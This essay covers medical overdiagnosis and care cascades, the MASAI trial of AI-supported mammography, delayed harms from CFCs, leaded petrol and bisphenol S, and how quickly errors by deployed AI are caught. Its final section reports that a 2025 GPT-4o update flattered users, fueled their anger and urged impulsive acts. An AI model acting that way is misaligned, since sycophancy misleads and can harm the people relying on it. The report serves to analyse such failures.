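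## Overdiagnosis and cascades of overtreatment in population data

Reviewers who read patients' records look for care that went wrong, so they have almost no chance of finding overdiagnosis. When a surgeon removes a tumor that would never have caused harm, the operation looks like a success in the patient's record. To find out whether she needed it, her doctors would have had to leave the tumor alone and wait.

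Overdiagnosis can show up in population statistics. Suppose a country starts screening for a cancer and the number of diagnoses triples. If the extra tumors are dangerous and early treatment works, deaths should fall. If the cancer is becoming more common, deaths should rise. If deaths stay flat, the simplest explanation is that most of the extra tumors would never have killed anyone.

A rise in diagnoses doesn't by itself show overdiagnosis, because screening also finds dangerous cancers sooner. If earlier detection explains the rise, the same people should have fewer diagnoses later on. Deaths could also stay flat if the disease became more common while treatment improved.

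### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening program in 1999. The program did not include thyroid cancer, but neck ultrasounds were cheap, and women often had one when they came for breast screening. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*.

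Ahn, Kim and Welch described the case in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the new tumors were very small, and the death rate had not changed in 20 years. MinnPost (2014) reports Welch's argument that if screening were saving lives, deaths would have fallen or at least risen more slowly.

The usual treatment is to remove all or part of the thyroid, after which most patients take replacement hormones for life. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an article's figures on more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation. In 11% of them, the nearby glands that control calcium stopped working properly, and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord.

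Diagnoses then fell sharply. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* gives rates of 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006, 115.0 in 2012 and 63.5 in 2015, and attributes the fall to public concern about overdiagnosis. Surgical complications also fell, and the death rate barely changed throughout. It is hard to believe that better treatment had offset a real increase in disease, because worse treatment would then have had to offset the decrease after 2012. However, three years may be too short for deaths from a slow-growing cancer to appear.

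The 2006 and 2012 rates of thyroid cancer diagnosis differ by about 68 diagnoses per 100,000 people a year. If all those patients had surgery, about eight would be left with a calcium disorder and one with a paralyzed vocal cord. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that the death rate from the disease was only about 0.5 per 100,000.

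Some doctors reject the idea of overdiagnosis altogether. *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (Grannis, 2026) quotes the radiologist Daniel Kopans, who calls it a myth created by people who do not provide care for women with breast cancer. But treating patients does not help a doctor recognize overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed patient looks just like one the doctor has cured. Kopans has a stronger argument if he means that we can learn little about breast cancer from thyroid cancer. The rate of overdiagnosis has to be estimated separately for each disease and each method of detection.

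### Why a fairly accurate test can give mostly false alarms

In a false alarm, unlike in overdiagnosis, the person the test flags doesn't have the disease, and follow-up tests usually show this. False alarms are common when the disease is rare, even if the test is good.

Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. One clinic uses it on 100,000 people at low risk, and another uses it on 100,000 people whose symptoms put them at high risk.

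| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Have the disease** | 500 | 20,000 |
| **Correctly flagged** | 450 | 18,000 |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 4,975 | 4,000 |
| **Share of flags that are false alarms** | 92% | 18% |

The test is equally accurate in both clinics, but in the low-risk clinic healthy people outnumber sick people by 199 to 1. Even with a small false positive rate, the test there flags more healthy people than sick ones.

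Retesting the 5,425 people flagged in the low-risk clinic with an equally accurate test, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, would leave 405 correct flags and about 249 false alarms. A second test that makes the same mistakes as the first would remove none of the false alarms.

Better follow-up tests do nothing about overdiagnosis. A biopsy of one of the small Korean tumors would correctly show cancer.

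### Care cascades

Follow-up tests have costs and risks of their own. Ishani Ganguli, a physician at Harvard, led two studies of the care cascades that result.

The first study, *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019), used insurance claims from 110,183 older Americans with no recorded heart disease who had cataract surgery. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, does not make this surgery safer for patients without heart disease, but many get one anyway. The study compared the 12,408 patients who had an ECG before surgery with the 97,775 who had no heart tests beforehand.

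Within 90 days, 15.9% of those who had an ECG also had at least one further event that could have followed from it, such as another heart test or a visit to a cardiologist. Most of these events would probably have happened anyway, because the comparison group also had many of them. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, Ganguli and colleagues attributed 5 to 11 extra events per 100 patients to the ECG. The lower figure excludes heart tests done before the operation, which doctors may have ordered as routine preparation. The extra care cost up to $565 per patient, or about $35 million a year nationally, ten times the cost of the ECGs.

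Even the lower figure may be too high. Doctors may have ordered some ECGs because of heart concerns they did not record. Total medical spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, about three times the amount that heart-related events accounted for. This suggests that these patients may have been sicker in ways the claims did not show. The claims also could not show whether the follow-up care was useful.

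In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American internists about the cascades of care that follow unexpected findings unrelated to the reason for a test. Of these internists, 94.4% had seen cascades that led to nothing important, and 90.9% had seen cascades that led to something important and treatable. But 31% saw the first kind at least once a month, compared with 15% for the second.

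Most of the internists (87%) said that cascades had harmed their patients, usually through anxiety, the burden of treatment, or cost. Only 16% reported physical harm. These are percentages of doctors, not patients, so they don't measure how often a cascade does harm. Fewer than half of the doctors invited gave usable answers, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

### Intervention bias and its proposed causes

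Foy and Filippone (2013) argue in *The case for intervention bias in the practice of medicine* that intervention bias exists in medicine. They rely on a series of conditional arguments, so their conclusion is only as strong as the premises. Evidence about the causes of the bias has to come from elsewhere.

One proposed cause is that people blame doctors more for omissions than for unnecessary care. A missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless scan rarely does. In Ganguli's survey, 31% of the doctors who had followed up their most recent unexpected finding cited fear of being sued as a reason, and 59% said the finding seemed clinically important. Doctors may not know their own motives well. According to the claims study, there is only weak evidence that malpractice reform reduces unnecessary testing.

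Payment is another cause of overtreatment, but it can't be the whole explanation. Welch said that Korean screening generated a fair amount of money through the biopsies that followed, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening*. But the Veterans Health Administration pays its doctors salaries, and about half of its cataract patients in 2017 still had at least one low-value test before surgery, as *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* reports.

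Doctors may also take credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The physician David Casarett calls unjustified belief in a treatment the "therapeutic illusion". Medical Xpress' *'Illusion of control' leads to inappropriate medical treatment use* (2016) describes studies in which doctors consistently overestimated the benefits of inappropriate tests and treatments. Overdiagnosis can strengthen the illusion. Suppose 100 people a year get a dangerous cancer and 50 survive. Screening then finds harmless tumors in another 900 people, who all live. The survival rate rises from 50% to 95%, although the same 50 people die. A doctor who sees only the survival rate has good reason to recommend more screening.

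These studies measured Korean diagnoses and American medical bills, but the explanations for the results are mostly conjecture, because none of the studies tested whether changing how doctors are blamed, paid or credited changes what they do.

### Missed disease and undertreatment

Doctors also miss disease, as with the man described earlier whose colon cancer went undetected for 22 months. In Ganguli's survey, 59% of internists had seen an unexpected finding lead to the discovery of a cancer, and some of those patients probably survived because of a test they did not strictly need.

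In South Korea, people with high incomes had more thyroid screening, diagnoses and surgical complications, but people with low incomes had a higher death rate. A country can apparently overdiagnose the rich while poorer people with dangerous tumors go without the care they need.

The retreat from screening may have done harm too. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality from the disease was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. It raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook high-risk cases. But if the study measured deaths per patient, as its breakdown by type of surgery suggests, mortality could also have risen because doctors diagnosed fewer harmless tumors. If 400 of 40,000 patients die, mortality is 1%. If doctors then stop diagnosing 20,000 harmless tumors, the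 same 400 deaths make it 2%, though nobody is worse off. Deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population would better show whether the retreat did harm.

### What the MASAI trial shows about AI and overdiagnosis

An AI system that looks for disease could reduce both kinds of error or find more of everything. The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening that Sánchez describes. The AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

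*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, added interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| **Called back for more tests** | 1,110 | 1,027 |
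| **False alarms** | 772 | 765 |
| **Cancers found** | 338 | 262 |
| **Of these, invasive** | 270 | 217 |
| **Of these, in situ (not yet invasive)** | 68 | 45 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. As in the low-risk clinic, few of the people screened had the disease, so about 70% of the women called back did not have cancer, even though screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

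The 12% drop in interval cancers reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is a difference of 11 cases, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) correctly calls the result noninferior. This means AI was not unacceptably worse, which is a weaker claim than saying it was better.

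The trial provides much less evidence about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues point out that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. This is somewhat reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Some of these would have become dangerous and some might never have caused symptoms, but we can't determine from the pathology reports how many.

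The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the difference should have been far larger, so most of the 76 would have surfaced later or not at all. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, from epocrates, reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This improvement doesn't show how many of the 76 were overdiagnosed, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success. In the extreme case where all 76 were overdiagnosed, excluding them would reduce the AI figure to about 76%.

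Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis from a randomized trial of screening if they follow both groups for long enough. At first the screened group has more diagnoses. The control group catches up as its cancers cause symptoms, and any excess that remains is an estimate of overdiagnosis. *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis using long-term follow-up* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 15 years of follow-up after a single prostate screening. It estimated that 11.7% of the cancers the screening detected were overdiagnosed, with a confidence interval from 0 to 26.7%.

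Doing the same with MASAI will be difficult. Both groups had regular screening, so the trial can measure only the overdiagnosis that AI adds. Many Swedish regions have also begun using AI. If women in the standard group now have AI-supported screening too, it may find the same harmless cancers in them, and the excess in the AI group will disappear even though those diagnoses were unnecessary.

The trial also tested an AI system that could not act on its findings. The radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the highest-risk 1.2%. If the system had called back all 3,800 women who scored 10, about 3,380 would have been false alarms, even if the group included every woman in the AI arm with a detected or interval cancer. The trial's actual number was 772. Nobody designed the score to decide callbacks on its own, but the comparison shows how much the radiologists contributed to the low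 false-alarm rate.

### Cheap searches for faults in software

The possible effects of cheap detection in software are inferred from the medical evidence, not measured. Ultrasound spread in South Korea because it cost little to add to another examination. An AI agent that reviews code for security flaws is similarly cheap to run, and unlike an ultrasound machine, it may also be able to fix the flaws it finds.

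Some of the agent's findings would be false alarms, which engineers could often rule out by trying to exploit the supposed flaw. The counterpart of overdiagnosis is finding a real flaw that would never have caused harm, such as one in a program that outsiders can't reach and the company will retire next year. A test would confirm the flaw, and the agent would repair it. But repairs sometimes break things, and a second agent might respond to the broken program by making more changes, much as one medical finding leads to another.

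Suppose an agent finds 1,000 real flaws in a company's systems. Left alone, 20 of them would eventually let an attacker in, but 3% of repairs cause a breakdown. Repairing all 1,000 prevents 20 break-ins and causes 30 breakdowns. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a breakdown, the repairs prevent much more damage than they cause. The company then has the agent look for subtler flaws, and it finds 20,000 more, of which another 20 would let an attacker in. Repairing these prevents 20 break-ins but causes 600 breakdowns. This second round of repairs does three times as much damage as it prevents, even though the company can report that it repaired 21,000 confirmed flaws in total.

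The comparison with medicine has limits. Engineers can test a repair before installing it and undo it afterwards, whereas removing a thyroid is permanent. Software also has attackers, who can use AI to search for the same flaws, so a flaw that was harmless last year may be dangerous now. In South Korea, flat death rates were evidence of needless thyroid surgery. A flat number of break-ins would be weaker evidence of needless repairs, because the repairs might be stopping a growing number of attacks. A company could still leave flaws in unreachable programs unrepaired and have the agent monitor them, repairing a flaw only if its program becomes reachable.

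## Case histories of technical substitutes whose harms appeared decades later

The surge in Korean thyroid surgery was visible in national statistics within about ten years. Some industrial chemicals that engineers introduced to replace something dangerous did damage for much longer before anyone noticed. The best-documented case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that made it safe to keep a refrigerator in the kitchen.

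### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are toxic, and methyl chloride also burns. Methyl chloride leaks killed several people in Chicago late in the decade. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked its engineer Thomas Midgley to find a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable. In 1928 he and his colleagues chose dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon-12.

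Midgley and his colleagues had a guinea pig breathe the gas, and it survived. The next batch killed the animal. Midgley later explained that only one of their five bottles of a starting chemical was pure, and that the other four had produced phosgene, a poison. They had happened to open the pure bottle first, and he believed they would otherwise have given up. In 1930 he filled his lungs with the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it. The US Bureau of Mines exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to air containing 20% Freon-12 for hours a day over several weeks, and found no serious lasting harm.

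The tests were sound, and people can still safely breathe the small amounts of CFCs that leak from a refrigerator. Manufacturers went on to put CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioners (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the remote Atlantic. Nearly all the gas ever released still seemed to be in the atmosphere, but he wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard.

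Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists in California, asked where the gas would eventually go. They published their answer in *Nature* in 1974. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, so they drift up to the stratosphere over several years. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

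Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The stability that made CFCs safe indoors also let them reach the stratosphere. Methyl chloride reacts readily, which makes it dangerous in a kitchen but also removes most of it from the air within about a year. Freon-12 lasts about 100 years. If emissions hold steady, the amount of a gas in the air eventually levels off at its annual emissions multiplied by its average lifetime, which is about one year's worth of emissions for methyl chloride and 100 years' worth for Freon-12.

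Manufacturers objected that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low readings, but its software had flagged them as suspect, and researchers were still checking them.

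Nobody had predicted this ozone hole. Scientists had forecast a loss of a few percent, spread over the globe and over decades. Their forecasts left out the clouds that form in the very cold air over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that these clouds help chlorine destroy ozone. Even the scientists who gave the warning had underestimated how fast the harm would come.

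### The slow recovery of the ozone layer

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, on September 16, 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by only about a third since their peak around 2000. It also cites the 2022 UN assessment, which projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A new assessment may revise these dates. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the new assessment's executive summary is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

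Weather makes the recovery hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds and quotes an estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

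The Protocol exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because experts wrongly expected that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. Emissions would then be about 19 times (7.2 × 2.63) what they would have been with a 0.5% escape rate and flat production. The study estimates that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. Its recovery date of about 2073 is less informative than the delay, because it is so far from the UN's 2040 that the two dates probably rest on different definitions or models.

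### Leaded petrol

An earlier success of Midgley's did even more direct harm to people. In 1921 he discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stops petrol (gasoline) from "knocking", or burning unevenly in the engine. Lead's toxicity, unlike the danger of CFCs, had been known to doctors for centuries.

Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. Workers at other plants also died. Midgley, who had already needed time off to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters. This demonstration, like his later one of inhaling Freon, could show at most that a single brief exposure did not kill him.

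At a conference on leaded petrol called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading expert on lead poisoning at work, argued that no amount of supervision makes lead safe and urged chemists to find something else. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

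A committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure and wider use might produce a different result, and asked for further research. The government did not follow this up. For the next four decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry, who held that small amounts of lead were natural and harmless.

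In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels doctors called normal were only typical, and far above what people would have had without industry. By then almost everyone was breathing lead, so researchers had no unexposed group left to compare with.

Some experts foresaw the harm from leaded petrol and others discounted it, which puts it close to what de Zwart calls a permitted outcome. Leaded petrol is also only partly a case of good faith. Some of the doctors who approved the fuel sincerely thought the doses too low to matter, but the companies selling it had a great deal of money at stake and knew that it had killed their workers.

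The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The drop closely tracked the fall in petrol lead, which is good evidence that petrol was a major source. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the 1925 conference. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

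Estimates of the damage are large but rough. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that lead from all sources killed 5.5 million people in 2019 through heart disease and strokes, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 8.3 million. The Global Burden of Disease project's earlier estimate for the same year was about 0.9 million, lower mainly because it counted only the deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Nobody knows how much of either death toll comes from petrol rather than from batteries, paint or pottery glazes. These estimates also depend on observational studies, since nobody could run a trial.

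### Successive substitution

Replacing a harmful chemical can create new problems. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how countries are now phasing out HCFCs and cutting back HFCs at the same time.

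*The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, when governments agreed to add these gases to the Montreal Protocol. Without that agreement, annual emissions were on course to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

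Switching from CFCs to HFCs still helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and a kilogram of Freon-12 traps roughly seven times as much heat over a century as a kilogram of HFC-134a, the gas that replaced it in car air conditioners. The warming from HFCs was also no surprise, since scientists knew early on that they trap heat, and governments listed them in the Kyoto climate agreement in 1997. Many new household refrigerators run on isobutane, a flammable gas of the kind Midgley set out to replace, but they use small amounts of it in well-sealed pipes.

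Bisphenol S is a better example of a replacement that nobody had examined closely enough. Manufacturers used the related chemical bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics, can linings and shop receipts. Researchers had reported as early as 1936 that BPA acts like the hormone estrogen. When parents and regulators began to worry about BPA in the 2000s, some companies switched to bisphenol S, which has a very similar structure. They could then truthfully label their products "BPA-free".

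Rochester and Bolden reviewed 32 studies of bisphenol S and another substitute in 2015 and found that both were about as hormonally active as BPA. But most of the studies were on cells, and the evidence in people comes largely from surveys that measure exposure and health at the same time, which cannot show that one caused the other. The European Union has listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern since 2023. Regulators disagree even about the safe dose of BPA, and the limit the EU's food safety authority set in 2023 is a thousand times lower than the one Germany's risk assessment institute proposed. Bisphenol S probably shares many of BPA's effects, but it is unsettled whether either has hurt many people at ordinary doses.

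### What the cases have in common

| Substitute | What people checked early on | What they left out or set aside |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Poisoning and fire | Chemistry of the stratosphere |
| **Leaded petrol** | Illness in adult men over months | Low doses over many years, and children |
| **HFCs** | Poisoning, fire and ozone | Warming, which scientists knew about |
| **Bisphenol S** | Whether the product contained BPA | Hormonal effects of the replacement |

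People tested each substitute mainly for the faults of the product it replaced, or for dangers they had already seen. This was sensible, but more testing of the same kind would not have revealed the later harms. The Bureau of Mines, for example, could have exposed animals to Freon-12 for ten years without learning about its effect on the ozone layer.

With CFCs and lead, the harm also built up where nobody was looking for it, in the upper atmosphere and in people's bones and blood. Monitoring is still incomplete. Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for, and in November 2026 governments again failed to agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

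By the time researchers had established the harm, people depended on the product. Oil companies had built refineries around leaded petrol, and carmakers had designed engines for it. Old refrigerators keep leaking CFCs long after factories stop making the gas. The Ozone Secretariat says that HFCs are still difficult to replace in medical inhalers and that some aircraft fire extinguishers have no fully workable alternative.

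### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well. In 1930 nobody knew that chlorine could destroy ozone in this way, so no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the danger. They fit the second half less well because change, though it took decades, was much easier than manufacturers had claimed. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

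Leaded petrol hardly fits Collingridge's dilemma. Its maker had suspended sales during the 1925 inquiry, when relatively few drivers depended on it, so a ban would have caused little disruption. Experts had also described the danger quite accurately, but they lacked proof, and the committee in effect required critics to prove the fuel dangerous before it would recommend a ban. The dilemma is common, but people who ignored a warning can also use it as an excuse.

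Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. This advice would have helped with CFCs, whose danger nobody could have forecast. But following it may mean giving up a better product because it would be hard to withdraw.

### What these histories cannot show

Historians chose these cases because they turned out badly. Suppose engineers introduce 1,000 substitutes over a century and ten do serious harm decades later. All ten passed narrow tests, and people came to depend on them. But the other 990 probably passed narrow tests too, and people depended on the useful ones. We therefore cannot use the features that the disasters share to predict which new substitutes are dangerous, or what share of them will be. These histories also do not show how often warnings about new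 hazards turn out to be false.

The selection also biases the record in the opposite direction, by leaving out harms that are hard to detect. Researchers could trace the ozone hole to CFCs partly because these gases have almost no natural sources. A substitute that slightly raised the rate of a common disease might never become a case history, for the same reason that doctors did not notice the deaths from steroids.

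Stories of disaster also tend to leave out the benefits. CFCs made refrigeration and air conditioning safer for millions of people, some of whom would otherwise have died from leaks, fires or spoiled food.

### Which AI effects could build up slowly

Most accidents with AI agents, unlike the harm from CFCs, do not accumulate out of sight, though they can be frequent and expensive. A wrong bank transfer does its damage at once and gives someone a reason to complain. The lost backups in the storage case went unnoticed for three weeks, but the loss did not grow during that time. Developers can also update a faulty model, whereas nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere.

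Effects too small to notice individually can slowly build up if each one lasts a long time. Suppose a company's agents add 10,000 lines of code a month that no employee has read, and the average line stays in use for eight years. The formula E × τ applies here too, so the unread code will level off at 960,000 lines (10,000 lines a month × 96 months). No single line does any harm, but the company may eventually be unable to repair its own systems without the agents.

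Loss of skill could accumulate if it lasts long enough. The Norwegian endoscopists in Pedersen and colleagues' study showed no large lasting decline after they stopped using AI, so the loss may be brief for experienced doctors. But a trainee who never learns to find a growth without AI might lack that skill throughout a 30-year career.

Errors in published text could also persist, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones, they gradually lose the rare cases in the original data. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevented this, so the danger depends on whether developers keep it.

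Researchers studying any of these effects could end up in the position Patterson described, with nobody unexposed left to study. A hospital that wants to know in 2040 whether AI has weakened its doctors' judgment will need to have tested doctors who trained without AI, and there will be fewer of them each year.

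## How quickly errors by deployed AI are found and corrected

Lead and CFCs did so much damage partly because decades passed before anyone stopped their use. An AI system can repeat an error a great many times in a few weeks, because it makes so many decisions. A simple formula covers both situations:

errors before correction = decisions per day × error rate × days to detect and fix the fault

Suppose an AI model makes a million decisions a day, and a fault makes 0.1% of them wrong. If its developer needs 30 days to find and fix the fault, the model makes 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 30 = 30,000 errors. Now suppose 50,000 clinicians each make 20 decisions a day and get 1% wrong. Together they also make a million decisions a day, but they make 300,000 errors in 30 days.

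By this count the model does far better than the clinicians. Its errors also stop after 30 days, while no single correction would end the clinicians' errors, because they have many separate causes.

### How 30,000 errors can be worse than 300,000

The formula does not account for how errors are distributed among patients. Clinicians make mistakes for different reasons, such as fatigue, a misread chart or an outdated guideline, so their errors are scattered over many patients. The model's fault produces an error whenever the same circumstances recur. Suppose it gets a drug dose wrong for people with a rare kidney disease, and the same 1,000 of them consult it every day. Over 30 days each gets 30 wrong answers, whereas a patient who relied on clinicians for 30 decisions would get an average of 0.3. Taking 30 wrong doses in a row could destroy a kidney, though a single one may do no harm.

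A second opinion also protects the clinicians' patients better than it protects the model's users. If two clinicians each err independently in 1% of cases, both are wrong in about one case in 10,000, but a second copy of the model would usually repeat the first one's mistake. Clinicians also prescribe differently, so someone might notice that patients on a lower dose did better, which can't happen if everyone gets the same dose.

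Correlated errors also make bad days much worse. If n decisions each have a probability p of being wrong, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). For the model's million daily decisions, with independent errors, this is about 32, so nearly every day would have between 900 and 1,100 errors. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 3,200. The average is still 1,000 a day, but there might be no errors for ten days and then 11,000 in one day. A hospital that can cope with 1,000 errors a day may be unable to cope with 11,000 at once.

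Correlated errors can be easier to trace and correct than unrelated ones, because a thousand identical complaints suggest a single cause. Ezell and colleagues note that one problem in an agent's training or standing instructions can cause "entire classes of incidents", and fixing that problem may end the whole class. Whether correlation does more harm than good therefore depends largely on how soon somebody notices the fault.

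### Detection and correction

The formula uses a fixed delay, but a fault that causes errors faster may also be discovered sooner. Suppose one error in 100 leads to a complaint, and the developer investigates after 50 complaints. The investigation then begins after about 5,000 errors, whether the system takes five days to make them or 50.

The rate at which a system makes errors matters more when complaints come late. In the storage accident, the auditors took three weeks to discover that their backups were lost. With the same delay, a system that makes 1,000 errors a day would make 21,000 before the first complaint, compared with 2,100 for one that makes 100 a day.

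Once someone detects a fault, the developer still has to correct it, which may mean withdrawing an update, repairing the damage and telling the people affected. Withdrawing an update can take only hours if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but it is much harder if people have downloaded copies, because the developer can't recall them.

### The CrowdStrike update

A fault in ordinary software can do a lot of damage even when the company withdraws it quickly. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a small file that added to what the program watches for, and the file made Windows crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company reversed the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

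*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That is an average of about 109,000 for each minute before CrowdStrike reversed the update. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was concentrated among CrowdStrike's customers. An office can keep working when one computer in 100 crashes, but not when they all do.

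Reversing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a separate workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Staff had to apply it by hand on each computer unless they could automate the process, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty update. The company normally sees that number vary by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

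CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but a bug in its checking software let the fault through. The company trusted the check partly because four earlier files of the same kind had worked since March, which Merton would have called an error of habit.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Excessive agreement in a chatbot is harder to notice than a computer crash because the chatbot may seem to be working well. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

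OpenAI's staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. It took about three days to detect the problem and up to two more to withdraw the update completely.

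Before release, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to release the update.

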